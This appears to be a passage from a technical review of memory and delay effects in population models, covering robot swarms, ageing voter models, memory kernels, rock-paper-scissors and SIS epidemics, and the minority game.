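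An exact average would now have to include random changes in the population the robots sample. Lerman and colleagues replaced x and y with the average red fractions of pucks and robots over the last h units of time. The rates then depend on the population's past, which makes the model a delay equation. After a jump in red pucks, robots continue to switch to red even when enough have done so, because their windows still include the time when too few had. The number of red robots overshoots, and later it overshoots in the other direction.

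The simulations used the same 20 robots, with the red share of pucks rising from 30 to 80 percent at 500 seconds and falling to 50 percent at 2,000 seconds. The population oscillated and then settled at the pucks' proportions. The oscillations were much stronger with the linear rule, and with the power rule they were noticeable only for the longer windows. Longer windows generally took longer to settle. At moderate window lengths, the linear rule still reached the target sooner.

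The equation reproduced these patterns only after Lerman and colleagues adjusted the window. They set h to 2, 8 and 16 observations for robots that remembered 10, 50 and 100 sightings. Each observation included about two sightings, so the windows should have covered 5, 25 and 50 observations. Lerman and colleagues suggest that the rest of the difference arises because the robots saw 5 metres ahead but moved only 2 metres between observations, so they often recorded the same things again.

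The adjustment affects more than the timing. Close to the target, the linear rule reduces to

d(p − μ)/dt = −εμ(1 − μ) × (the average of p − μ over the last h units of time)

and its oscillations die out only if εμ(1 − μ)h is less than π²/2, or about 4.9. With half the pucks red and one decision per observation, the limit is about 20 observations. The equation would therefore predict endless oscillations for windows of 25 or 50 observations, whereas the simulated ones decayed.

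Repeated sightings make estimates noisier without shortening the time a window covers. Under the linear rule, this noise makes some robots switch even when the population is exactly on target, which damps the oscillations. The averaged equation leaves out this damping, and the fitted windows may be shorter to compensate.

Burridge and colleagues found a similar limit, and in their case a delay equation predicted it without adjustment. When agents had a chance to switch about once every 1,000 rounds, lasting oscillations appeared once the window exceeded about 400 rounds. They then let agents with windows of 10 and 1,000 rounds compete, and agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. The long-memory agents started as a small minority and multiplied until they were common enough to cause oscillations. The short-memory agents could exploit these oscillations because they detected each swing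 sooner, and the two types continued to coexist close to the point where oscillations begin.

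## Voters who grow less likely to change their minds

People may become harder to persuade the longer they have held an opinion, whereas a stick-pulling robot is certain to let go once its timer runs out. Physicists study this growing resistance to persuasion with the voter model, in which agents copy one another's opinions.

### Copying, noise and age

In the voter model, each of N agents holds opinion A or B. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour. In the simplest case, all agents are neighbours of each other. One unit of time is N steps, so each agent updates once per unit of time on average.

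Let x be the fraction of agents that hold A. Agents move from B to A at a rate proportional to (1 − x)x, and from A to B at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). These flows cancel, so x has no tendency to rise or fall. A finite population of N agents still reaches consensus eventually, but only through random fluctuations, and the average time this takes grows in proportion to N.

In the noisy voter model, or Kirman's model, agents can also change their minds independently of other agents. The updating agent picks A or B at random with probability a and otherwise copies as before, so consensus is never permanent.

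With ageing, an agent copies only with probability p_i, which falls as its age i rises. Age is the number of updates since the agent last changed its opinion. Peralta, Khalil and Toral (2019), in *Reduction from non-Markovian to Markovian dynamics*, use p_i = b/(i + c). The examples below take b = c = 1, so an agent that has just switched (age 0) always copies at its next update, while one of age 9 copies a tenth of the time. This form produces the long-tailed gaps between changes that researchers have found in records of human activity, although a mixture of quick and slow people can also produce long gaps.

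If a fraction y of the population holds the other opinion, an agent of age i switches at its next update with probability

s_i(y) = a/2 + (1 − a)·p_i·y

When a = 0.1 and 60 percent of the population disagrees with an agent, the agent switches with probability 0.59 at age 0, 0.10 at age 9 and 0.055 at age 99. Almost all of the probability at age 99 comes from noise.

The ages give the population a memory. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents hold A. If all the A-holders have age 9 and all the B-holders have age 0, A initially gains about 18 agents per unit of time. If the ages are swapped, A initially loses about 20. The split is 60 to 40 in both cases, so the split alone is not enough to predict what happens next. The process becomes memoryless again once each agent's state includes its age, because the formula for s_i uses only present opinions and ages.

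### Equations that sort voters by age

Let A_i be the fraction of the whole population that holds A and has age i, and define B_i in the same way. The mean-field equations for the A-holders are

dA_i/dt = [1 − s_(i−1)(1 − x)]·A_(i−1) − A_i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on

dA_0/dt = Σ s_i(x)·B_i − A_0, summing over all ages i

In the first equation, the gain comes from agents one update younger that have kept their opinion. The loss is simply A_i because every update takes an agent out of its age group, either to the next age or to age zero in the other opinion. In the second equation, the gain consists of agents of any age that have just left B. The equations for B are the same with the opinions exchanged. Adding everything up gives

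dx/dt = Σ s_i(x)·B_i − Σ s_i(1 − x)·A_i

The age groups resemble the stages of the linear chain trick, but the chance of switching changes from one group to the next. Ages have no upper limit, so the model has infinitely many equations.

### Slower voters, faster consensus

Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer (2007), in *Decelerating microdynamics can accelerate macrodynamics in the voter model*, used age groups of this kind to study a model without noise. Each agent has an inertia, which rises by μ for every unit of time it keeps its opinion, up to a maximum of 0.9. The agent's chance of copying is one minus its inertia. Growing inertia can speed up consensus, even though a fixed inertia of 0.9 for every agent would make the process take ten times as long.

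In most of the simulations, inertia sped up consensus over some range of μ. The average time to consensus was shortest at an intermediate value of μ, where it was well below the time without inertia. Stark and colleagues found this on square lattices of up to 900 agents, on lattices with some links rewired at random, and in fully connected populations of 100 to 10,000. They averaged each result over at least 1,000 runs. The effect was barely noticeable for agents arranged in a line and grew stronger with more dimensions or more random links. In fully connected populations, the shortest consensus time grew only with the logarithm of N.

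The age equations explain the speed-up, because they imply that A's share grows exactly when the average A-holder has more inertia than the average B-holder. If A has a small lead, its holders meet disagreement less often, so they switch less often and grow older, which makes them harder to persuade. The lead therefore grows without the help of random fluctuations. But if inertia builds up too quickly, it also entrenches the last holders of the minority opinion and delays consensus.

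Stark and colleagues solved their equations numerically, starting from a tiny majority. The predicted consensus times agreed well with simulations when μ was large but were too long when μ was small, because the equations leave out the fluctuations that mainly drive consensus in that case. *Slower is faster* (2009) simplifies the model to two levels of inertia and again finds that slower individuals can reach consensus faster.

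Whether the population reaches consensus depends on how p_i falls. Peralta, Khalil and Toral (2019), in *Ordering dynamics in the voter model with aging*, analysed fully connected populations without noise and checked the results in simulations of 100,000 agents. If p_i falls to a level above zero, the minority shrinks exponentially. If p_i falls to zero more slowly than 1/i, the population also reaches consensus. If it falls faster than 1/i, the population freezes with both opinions still present.

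The reason is that the sum of all the p_i is then finite, which gives an agent a nonzero chance of never copying again. For example, if p_i starts at one half and halves with every update, an agent whose neighbours all disagree with it has a 29 percent chance of keeping its opinion forever. In the borderline case, p_i = b/(i + c), the minority shrinks slowly, as t^(−b). Agents that instead become more willing to copy with age end up evenly split.

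Counting age in updates is only a convenience. Baron, Peralta and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical and numerical treatment of continuous ageing in the voter model*, let age be the actual time τ since an agent's last switch. The age groups then merge into a density A(τ, t), which without noise obeys

∂A/∂t + ∂A/∂τ = −p(τ)·(1 − x)·A(τ, t)

The left side increases every agent's age at the same rate as time. The right side removes agents that switch, and a separate condition adds them to the other opinion at age zero. Baron and colleagues found the same outcomes as in the version with discrete ages. Close to consensus, they could also eliminate age from the equations, leaving a single equation for the minority's share with a memory kernel. This works because almost every agent that a minority agent meets there disagrees with it, so its chance of keeping its opinion to a given age hardly depends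 on how x changes.

### Removing the ages

When the model includes noise, Peralta and colleagues can remove the ages without leaving a memory kernel. They assume that the ages settle quickly for any given mix of opinions, while x changes slowly.

The calculation starts by holding x fixed until the ages settle. Setting dA_i/dt to zero gives

A_i = A_0·[1 − s_0(1 − x)]·[1 − s_1(1 − x)] ··· [1 − s_(i−1)(1 − x)]

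so the number of A-holders of age i is the number of newcomers times the chance of lasting i updates. These groups must add up to x. To add them, define

T(y) = 1 + [1 − s_0(y)] + [1 − s_0(y)]·[1 − s_1(y)] + …

T(y) is the average time an agent keeps an opinion when a fraction y of the population disagrees with it. The groups sum to A_0·T(1 − x), which must equal x, so A_0 = x/T(1 − x).

Once the ages have settled, agents leave A as fast as newcomers arrive, which is at rate A_0. The average A-holder therefore switches at rate 1/T(1 − x), and by the same argument the average B-holder switches at rate 1/T(x). Letting x move again gives

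dx/dt = (1 − x)/T(x) − x/T(1 − x)

This is an ordinary rate equation with one variable and no memory. The same two rates give a master equation for the number of A-holders.

For the example with p_i = 1/(i + 1), the effective rate has a simple formula:

1/T(y) = (a/2)^(1 − κy), where κ = (1 − a)/(1 − a/2)

The table compares it with the rate in the ordinary noisy voter model when a = 0.1.

| Share holding the other opinion | Switching rate without ageing | Effective rate with ageing |
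|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Without ageing, the rate at which agents change their minds rises linearly with the disagreement they face. Ageing makes this relationship curved overall, because agents that face little disagreement also tend to be old. Among agents of the same age, the relationship is still linear.

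Suppose 70 percent of agents hold A. Without ageing, the flow out of A is 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224 and the flow into it is 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.204, so the majority shrinks. With ageing, the flow out is 0.082 and the flow in is 0.109, so the majority grows.

### A majority that survives noise

In the ordinary noisy voter model, near-consensus is the most likely condition only if the noise level a is below 2/(N + 2). This threshold is about 2 percent for 100 agents and 0.02 percent for 10,000, so in a large population even slight noise leads to a roughly even split. Artime, Peralta and colleagues (2018) found in *Aging-induced continuous phase transition* that ageing produces a threshold that does not vanish as the population grows, which makes the change a true phase transition.

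Artime and colleagues used p_i = 1/(i + 2) and looked for steady states of the age equations. For fully connected populations, they calculated a threshold of 0.0756, and simulations of several population sizes gave 0.0753 ± 0.0006. Below the threshold, one opinion holds a lasting majority, and its holders are older on average than those in the minority. Above it, the two groups are equal in size and average age.

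The majority shrinks continuously as a rises to the threshold. With p_i = 1/(i + 1), the steady-state equation gives a majority of 99 percent at a = 0.02, 91 percent at a = 0.1 and 63 percent at a = 0.2. The majority disappears at a = 0.208. Artime and colleagues showed that such transitions belong to the same class as those in the Ising model, a standard model of how a magnet loses its magnetisation when heated. Their simulations supported this on lattices of two, three and four dimensions and on random networks with an average of six links per agent.

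For p_i = 1/(i + 1), the link with magnets is explicit. Writing m = 2x − 1 for the difference between the two opinions' shares, the steady states satisfy

m = tanh[½κ·ln(2/a)·m]

which has the same form as the mean-field equation for the Ising magnet. Less noise plays the part of a lower temperature.

In all these models, an old agent is as likely as a young one to change its mind spontaneously. *Complete aging in the noisy voter model enhances consensus formation* (2024) describes a model in which spontaneous changes also become rarer with age, which can strengthen consensus further.

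### What the reduced model loses

The reduced equation has the same steady states as the full age equations, because in a steady state the ages have settled. Its predictions of how x changes over time are less reliable.

In the example with p_i = 1/(i + 1), the average age settles over a time of about 2/a. At a = 0.2 this is 10 units of time, while the reduced equation predicts that a small lead takes 77 units to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the ages settle before the lead changes much, as the equation assumes. At a = 0.1 the ages take 20 units to settle, but the equation predicts that the lead grows by the same factor in only 6, so the assumption fails.

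For p_i = 1/(i + 2), Peralta and colleagues estimate that x changes more slowly than the ages whenever a is between 0.045 and 1. The difference is small over much of this range; at a = 0.5, their formulas give about 6 time units for x and 4 for the ages. It is clear only near the threshold, where x changes very slowly. Without noise, the method generally fails. At consensus, x stays constant, but everyone keeps getting older, so the ages never settle.

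Even close to the threshold, x changes about three times too fast in the reduced equation. Peralta and colleagues calculated that the equation's right side must be multiplied by 0.316 there to match the age equations. When A is gaining, many of its holders have adopted it recently and are easier to win back than the settled ages imply. This slows x by an amount proportional to its speed, so the relative error remains even when x changes very slowly.

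The reduction also discards information about which side's supporters are older. For both of the 60 to 40 populations described at the start of this section, it predicts that A will gain 1.6 agents per unit of time. In fact, A initially gains 18 per unit of time in one and loses 20 in the other. In simulations of 100,000 agents, Peralta and colleagues found that populations with the same opinions but different ages started out differently, then approached the same path. A modeller therefore needs the ages to predict what follows a sudden mass conversion, because all the converts have age zero and are easy to persuade again.

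The two groups disagree about how well the reduction works near the threshold. Peralta and colleagues consider it most reliable there, and the fluctuations they predicted closely matched simulations of several population sizes. Baron and colleagues used the same method with continuous ages to predict how the population's split would vary over time, and checked it against simulations of 100 agents. They say the method applies only where there is a single steady state, and not near the threshold or beyond it, but they do not derive this limit. Peralta and colleagues' comparison is strong evidence that the reduction can describe fluctuations near the threshold. However, their own estimate also implies that the method is unreliable far below the threshold, because ages settle slowly when there is little noise.

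### Ageing compared with nonlinear copying

The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a linear model with ageing as equivalent to a nonlinear model without it. If the two were equivalent in every respect, an observer could never distinguish agents with memory from memoryless agents that respond nonlinearly to disagreement.

Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2025), in *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models*, compared the two kinds of model by expressing both in the same form:

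dm/dt = (um − vm³)(1 − m²) − am

The coefficients u and v come from expanding each model's rate equation around an even split. For the ageing models, the expansion uses the reduced equation, which no longer includes the ages. The values of u, v and a determine whether a model has a transition and, if so, what kind.

Without noise, nonlinear voter models and ageing models behave alike. In a nonlinear voter model, an agent's chance of switching is the fraction of agents that disagree with it, raised to some power. As this power rises above one, the population's long-run state jumps from an even split to complete consensus. Ageing models make the same jump when p_i changes from rising to falling with age.

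The memoryless and ageing models behave differently when noise is added. In a memoryless model where an agent copies only if q randomly chosen agents all disagree with it, the majority disappears smoothly as noise increases for q from 2 to 5, but collapses suddenly for larger q. Llabrés and colleagues found only smooth transitions in the ageing model, whatever values they chose for the initial and final copying probabilities and the speed of the change between them. At some noise levels, a majority formed only when the final copying probability was neither too low nor too high. This resembles the finding that consensus was fastest at intermediate inertia.

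This difference depends on the shape of the ageing function. Peralta and colleagues also studied delayed ageing, in which agents always copy until they reach a certain age, then become reluctant to. If the delay is long enough, the majority collapses suddenly as noise increases. Over a range of noise levels, an even split and a majority for either opinion are all stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. An observer therefore can't tell from a sudden collapse alone whether agents are ageing or only responding nonlinearly to one another.

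## Competition and contagion with long or irregular waiting times

The equations for ageing voters need a separate variable for every age. A modeller can instead track only the number of agents in each state, and make the present rate of change depend on past numbers through a memory kernel. This works for almost any distribution of waiting times, including heavy-tailed ones, where most waits are short but a few are extremely long.

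### From waiting times to a memory kernel

Suppose that agents arrive in a state at rate q(t) and that each waits there for a random time. Let ψ(τ) be the probability density of a wait of length τ, and S(τ) the probability that a wait lasts longer than τ. The number of agents in the state, n(t), and the rate at which they leave, J(t), are

n(t) = ∫ S(t − u)·q(u) du

J(t) = ∫ ψ(t − u)·q(u) du

with both integrals running from 0 to t. Agents present at the start count as arrivals at time zero.

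A rate equation needs J in terms of n, without q. The Laplace transform, f̂(s) = ∫ f(t)·e^(−st) dt, turns both integrals into products: n̂ = Ŝ·q̂ and Ĵ = ψ̂·q̂. Dividing one by the other eliminates q̂. Since Ŝ(s) = [1 − ψ̂(s)]/s, this gives Ĵ = K̂·n̂, where

K̂(s) = s·ψ̂(s)/[1 − ψ̂(s)]

Transforming back gives the departure rate as a weighted sum over the past:

J(t) = ∫ K(t − u)·n(u) du

The function K is the memory kernel. If waits are exponential with rate a, then ψ̂(s) = a/(a + s) and K̂(s) = a for every s. The kernel then gives weight only to the present moment, and J(t) = a·n(t), as in an ordinary rate equation.

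Now suppose that each arriving agent tosses a coin to decide whether to leave at a rate of 1.0 or 0.1 per hour. The formula gives

J(t) = 0.55·n(t) − 0.2025 ∫ e^(−0.55(t − u))·n(u) du

The first term is the average rate for new arrivals. The second reduces it because the fast agents leave first.

The total weight of a kernel, K̂(0), is one divided by the mean wait, here 1/5.5 per hour. So if nothing else can end a wait, the distribution of waiting times affects the long-run numbers only through its mean.

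A generalised master equation replaces constant rates with kernels. *Generalized Master Equations for Non-Poisson Dynamics on Networks* (Hoffmann, Porter and Lambiotte, 2011) derives one for walkers that can leave a place by several routes. Each route opens after its own random time, and the walker takes the first to open. The walker is therefore more likely to take a route that often opens quickly than another with the same mean time.

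### Rock, paper, scissors

Vilk, Mobilia and Assaf (2025), in *Non-Markovian Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, studied this kind of race in a population of fixed size N. An A can kill a B and replace it with another A. Likewise, Bs replace Cs and Cs replace As. In the memoryless version, the population-wide rates of these three events are N·k_A·ab, N·k_B·bc and N·k_C·ca, where a, b and c are the fractions of the three species.

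In the averaged equations, the fractions of the three species cycle forever around a coexistence point. In a finite population, random fluctuations eventually leave only one species. With constant rates and at least about 100 individuals, the species with the lowest rate is the most likely to survive. If A is slow to kill Bs, more Bs survive to kill Cs, which are A's only enemies.

Vilk and colleagues varied the distribution of waiting times for A's kills but kept the mean fixed. They tried power-law waits, with density αΛ/(1 + Λτ)^(α+1), and gamma waits, with density proportional to τ^(α−1)·e^(−Λτ). Power-law waits approach exponential ones as α grows, and gamma waits are exponential at α = 1.

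The clocks in this model time events across the whole population rather than for each individual, so a wait is the time between successive kills by any A. In the equations, all clocks also restart after every event, because each event changes the numbers that the rates depend on.

Let λ be the memoryless rate of A's kills and μ the combined rate of the other two events. The probability that no other event happens during a wait of length τ is e^(−μτ), so A's kill comes first with probability ψ̂(μ). The generalised master equation contains a kernel for this race. Over times much longer than a typical wait, the kernel acts like a constant rate

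μ·ψ̂(μ)/[1 − ψ̂(μ)]

for any given mix of species. This is the earlier formula for K̂ with s replaced by μ. Dividing by λ gives a factor Θ, and the equations become ordinary rate equations again:

da/dt = Θ·k_A·ab − k_C·ca

db/dt = k_B·bc − Θ·k_A·ab

dc/dt = k_C·ca − k_B·bc

For gamma-distributed waiting times, Θ = χ/[(1 + χ/α)^α − 1], where χ = μ/λ. Θ therefore changes with the present mix of species but does not depend on earlier mixes.

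At the coexistence point, all three events must be equally frequent, so A's kill must come first a third of the time. Solving ψ̂(μ) = 1/3 for gamma waits gives the table below. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The shares assume k_A = k_B = k_C = 1, and the last column gives the k_A below which A is the likely survivor when k_B = k_C = 1.

| α for gamma waits | Coefficient of variation | Θ at coexistence | Shares of A, B and C | Critical k_A |
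|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 2 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 16%, 16%, 68% | 0.23 |
| 1/4 | 2.0 | 10 | 8%, 8%, 83% | 0.10 |

Irregular timing makes A effectively faster, which is a disadvantage in this game. Most of its waits are much shorter than the mean, and its rare long waits matter little because another event usually ends them. The mean and variance of the waits do not determine the size of this effect. Power-law waits with α = 3 have the same mean and variance as gamma waits with α = 1/3, but the critical k_A is 0.74 for the power law and 0.23 for the gamma distribution.

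In simulations of 100,000 individuals, the average shares agreed well with the predicted coexistence points. The predicted critical rates also separated the cases where A survived from those where it died out in smaller populations, with 999 individuals for power-law waits and 300 for gamma waits. When the other two species also had irregular enough waits, A could survive even with k_A well above 1.

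The rate equations do not predict whether B or C survives when A loses. With exponential waits and k_B = k_C, B and C are equally likely to win, but C usually won when A's gamma waits were very irregular. Vilk and colleagues explain that A then kills Bs so quickly that almost none are left to kill C.

This error must arise after Vilk and colleagues remove the memory, when they average over fluctuations and infer the survivor from the coexistence point. The constant rate above gives exactly the right probability that the next kill is A's. Survival depends only on the order of events, so a master equation with this rate would predict the right survivor, though not the exact timing of events.

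### When waiting changes the number of stable states

*Escape from a metastable state in non-Markovian population dynamics* (Vilk and Assaf, 2024) applies the same reduction to a single population with power-law waits between births and memoryless deaths. In one example, births became more frequent as the population grew. With memoryless births, the population had a single, high stable size. Moderately heavy tails in the waits between births added a low stable size, and very heavy tails left only the low one.

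Heavier tails slow births in this model but speed up A's kills in rock-paper-scissors. The effects differ because Vilk and Assaf let the mean wait grow as the tail gets heavier. Their result therefore combines the effects of longer waits and more irregular ones.

When α is below 1, the mean wait is infinite. This does not matter while deaths can interrupt the wait and restart it. But an empty population has no deaths to interrupt the wait for the next birth, so the model no longer has a stationary state.

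### The epidemic threshold

In a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) epidemic on a network, infected individuals can infect their neighbours until they recover and become susceptible again. Infection therefore competes with recovery. The usual measure of a disease's strength is the mean recovery time divided by the mean time to infect a neighbour. The epidemic threshold is the value of this ratio above which infection persists.

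In *Non-Markovian Infection Spread Dramatically Alters the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Threshold in Networks*, Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp (2013) kept recovery memoryless but drew infection times from Weibull distributions. A shape parameter of 1 gives exponential times, smaller values give more irregular ones, and larger values give more regular ones. In simulations on random networks, scale-free networks (which have a few highly connected nodes) and square grids, more irregular infection times lowered the epidemic threshold.

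In that study, each infected node makes repeated attempts to infect each neighbour. If nodes recover at rate δ, the average number of attempts per neighbour before recovery is ψ̂(δ)/[1 − ψ̂(δ)]. The table shows the results of applying this formula to the thresholds measured on grids.

| Weibull shape | Measured threshold | Attempts per neighbour at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
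| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of five, but the numbers of attempts differ by only about a quarter. Cator and colleagues argued for this measure in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times* (2013). The remaining difference probably arises because irregular attempts come in bursts, so more of them are wasted on a neighbour that is already infected.

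### One effective rate, and when it fails

Starnini, Gleeson and Boguñá (2017), in *Equivalence between non-Markovian and Markovian dynamics in epidemic spreading processes*, accounted for these wasted attempts. At any moment, the chance of infection across a link depends on the time since the last attempt. They averaged this chance over all links between infected and susceptible nodes in the epidemic's steady state. A memoryless epidemic with this average as its infection rate has the same steady state.

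They tested the result on grids and three kinds of random network, with infection times ranging from very irregular to almost periodic. For each network, the share of infected nodes followed the same curve when plotted against the effective rate. This confirms the equivalence but doesn't predict it, because they measured the effective rate in the same simulations. An approximate formula based on the waiting times and the average number of neighbours is a stronger test, and it worked nearly as well. On grids, it gave a threshold of 0.419 for a Weibull shape of 0.5 and 0.420 for a shape of 2, close to the known value of 0.412 for a memoryless epidemic.

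The argument requires memoryless recovery. Suppose a node's only neighbour infected it and both are still infected. The neighbour must have been infected for longer, so without memoryless recovery, the neighbour's chance of recovering depends on what is known about the node. A single average recovery rate cannot account for this.

The infection clock must also start when a node becomes infected, whatever the state of its neighbours. Feng, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Equivalence and its invalidation between non-Markovian and Markovian spreading dynamics*, compared this rule with one in which the clock starts only when one end of a link is infected and the other is susceptible. Under the second rule, a neighbour's recovery restarts the clock. Nodes with many infected neighbours are soon reinfected, so the clocks on their links have usually been running for less time than those of nodes with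 few infected neighbours. If the chance of infection changes with how long the clock has been running, no single rate is right for both kinds of node.

An effective rate can still be nearly right under the second rule if infection is widespread and most nodes have more than a few neighbours. Most clocks are then close to zero, so the infection rate at age zero is a good approximation of the changing rate. If infection is memoryless, the rate doesn't depend on the clock's age, and the equivalence holds under both rules.

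Under the first rule, Feng, Cai and colleagues found an equivalence even when recovery was not memoryless. This appears to contradict Starnini and colleagues, but Feng and Cai's equations ignore the correlations between neighbours that cause the problem. Their simulations agreed well with these equations on networks averaging ten or more neighbours per node, where correlations should be weaker than on a grid.

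### The right ending and the wrong beginning

An effective rate chosen to match long-run behaviour may still give the wrong path towards it, as happened with the reduced equation for ageing voters. Suppose that a disease gives lasting immunity, each case initially infects two other people on average, and people are infectious for an average of ten days. If recovery is memoryless, early cases double every 6.9 days. If everyone is equally infectious for exactly ten days, they double every 4.3 days, because people pass on the infection after an average of five days instead of ten. Both epidemics eventually infect 80 percent of a large, well-mixed population.

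A memoryless model with the correct number of infections per case therefore predicts the final total correctly but grows much too slowly at the start. Fitting the model to early data instead makes its predicted total too high. In the epidemic with a fixed infectious period, there are 4.9 new infections for every recovery during early growth, because today's recoveries come from the smaller number of people infected ten days ago. In a memoryless model, this ratio equals the number of infections per case, so the fitted model would predict that 99 percent of people become infected.

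In *Validity of Markovian modeling for transient memory-dependent epidemic dynamics*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that a memoryless model can approximate the whole course of a memory-dependent epidemic only when the average time from a person's infection to the infections they cause equals the average time from infection to removal, by recovery or death. If the average time to infecting others is shorter, a memoryless model fitted to early data overestimates the size of the epidemic, and if it is longer, the model underestimates it. In their simulations, the error depended mainly on the ratio of the two averages and hardly at all on the shapes of the distributions. They calculated that the average time to infecting others was shorter than the average time to removal for COVID-19, SARS, H1N1 influenza and smallpox, so memoryless forecasts would be too high for all four.

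When the two averages differ, the modeller has to keep the history to predict the transient. The equations of Feng, Cai and colleagues track how long each node has been infected or susceptible, and they closely matched the rise of infection in most of the group's simulations.

### Clocks that restart

All these models specify either the waiting-time distribution in advance or how it depends on the present population. Certain events restart a clock, and nothing before the restart affects the next wait. The modeller can therefore calculate the kernel before solving for the population.

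Learning removes both advantages. Suppose an agent stays longer in a state if its earlier stays there had good results. Two agents that arrive together may then have different chances of leaving, because their earlier stays had different results. The time since arrival is no longer enough to predict when either will leave, and returning to the state does not erase what an agent has learned. If the results also depend on what other agents do, the waiting times depend on the population's past, which the model is supposed to predict. A kernel calculated in advance cannot describe such agents, so the model must also track what they have learned.

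## Traders who share a record of past outcomes

Traders learn from prices that their own trades have helped to set. The minority game is a highly simplified model of such a market. Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, based it on a problem by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded.

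In each round, an odd number N of agents choose between side 0 and side 1, and those on the less crowded side win. All agents see the same record, which lists the winning sides of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record. With m = 3, there are eight possible records, from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies.

Before the game, each agent draws a few strategies at random (two in the examples below) and keeps them throughout. After every round, the agent gives a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, including those it did not use. It then plays the strategy with the most points.

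The past affects an agent through both the public record and its private scores. All agents share the record, which covers only the last m rounds. The scores differ between agents and go back to the start of the game.

### Better and worse than chance

At most (N − 1)/2 agents can win a round, and fewer win when the split is more uneven. The usual measure of this shortfall is the volatility σ, the standard deviation of the number of agents on one side. If everyone chose at random, σ² would be N/4, so σ would be about 5.0 for 101 agents.

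The ratio σ²/N depends on m and N almost entirely through α = 2^m/N, the number of possible records per agent. When α is very large, the agents do no better than chance. As α falls, σ²/N drops well below the random level, reaches a minimum near α = 0.34, and then climbs far above the random level. The table shows where 101 agents fall on this curve.

| Length of record, m | Possible records | α | Estimated σ (5.0 if random) |
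|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | about 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | near the minimum, at least 2.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

The estimates for m = 5 and m = 6 come from a large-population formula discussed below. The estimate for m = 3 comes from a rough calculation of how crowds form. For any record, about half the agents have two strategies that disagree. After the record first appears, these agents' scores shift by a point towards the side that won. When the record next appears, about 64 of the 101 agents choose that side, so it loses. The two shifts then cancel, and the following appearance is close to random. Large crowds therefore form about every second time each record appears.

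With m = 6, an agent's scores combine results from many more records, so a single result rarely changes which strategy is ahead. Many agents also settle permanently on one strategy, and their fixed choices partly offset one another. *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* points out that the probability that any set of agents will make particular choices is not the product of their individual probabilities. A model that treated the agents as independent would miss the effect, because the average number on each side is N/2 whatever the volatility.

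### Replacing the record with random strings

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna (1999) tested whether the curve can be explained by how well agents use the last m outcomes. The test replaced the record with a new random string of m digits in every round. All agents saw the same string and responded to it as if it were real.

The volatility curve hardly changed. Cavagna simulated up to 101 agents for 10,000 rounds, after discarding the first 10,000, and averaged the main comparison over 100 sets of strategies. The minimum stayed in the same place, and volatility depended on the numbers of agents and strategies per agent as before. When each agent received a different random string, however, the population did no better than chance. Cavagna concluded that agents need to receive the same information, but that it need not be true. In this view, m matters because it determines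 how many strategies exist, not because it measures how far back agents can see.

The test removes the public memory, but agents keep a private one in the scores they give their strategies. They still update these scores after every round, so the scores depend on everything that has happened since the start. The title of Cavagna's paper is therefore broader than its result.

Other work shows that the private scores do matter. *Minority games with finite score memory* (Challet, De Martino and colleagues, 2004) studies versions in which agents gradually forget old points. No agent then settles permanently on one strategy, and no analytical method available at the time satisfactorily explained the observed behaviour.

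Starting scores can also have a permanent effect, even when two populations have the same strategies and information. In *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, Heimel and Coolen (2001) examined what happens as α approaches zero when the information is random. If agents start with little or no preference between their strategies, σ relative to the random level grows as 1/√α. If the initial preference exceeds a critical value, σ instead shrinks as √α.

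### Where the real record matters

Challet and Marsili (2000), in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, replied that Cavagna's result holds on only one side of the minimum. A real record gains a new digit and loses its oldest at each step, so 011 can be followed only by 110 or 111. If both sides are equally likely to win after every record, all records appear equally often in the long run. Random strings then appear with the right frequencies but in the wrong order.

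This is the case when α is below its critical value of about 0.34. Above that value, one side wins more often after some records, which makes certain records more common than others. In simulations with m = 8, real and random records gave the same volatility below the critical value, but above it real records gave lower volatility, and more agents settled on a single strategy. Challet and Marsili explain that uneven frequencies reduce the effective number of records, so the population behaves as if α were smaller.

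They add that random records would give the right results if drawn with the correct frequencies. A modeller could then ignore the order of past outcomes. But the frequencies depend on the agents' choices, so the modeller has to solve or simulate the game to find them.

Later simulations also found that volatility below the critical value of α depends on whether the record is real. Ho, Man and colleagues (2004), in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, simulated up to about 3,000 agents and values of α down to 0.01, whereas earlier work had used about 100 agents and values above 0.1. Cavagna's finding is therefore a good approximation for small populations near the volatility minimum, but not a general law.

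### One trader in place of the population

Random information makes the theory simple enough to solve for a very large population. Heimel and Coolen use a batch version of the game, in which agents update their scores only after many rounds, using the average result over all possible records. Each agent has two strategies. Let q be half the difference between their scores, and let s be the sign of q, which is +1 when the agent is using the first strategy and −1 when it is using the second.

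In the full model, each agent's q depends on the choices of all the others, with weights set by how similar their strategies are. Heimel and Coolen average over all the ways of drawing the strategies and let N go to infinity. This procedure, called generating functional analysis, leaves a single equation for a representative agent:

q(t + 1) = q(t) − α Σ R(t, t′)·s(t′) + √α·η(t), summing over all t′ up to t

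The sum contains the agent's own past choices, weighted by a memory kernel R. The last term, η, is random noise correlated over time.

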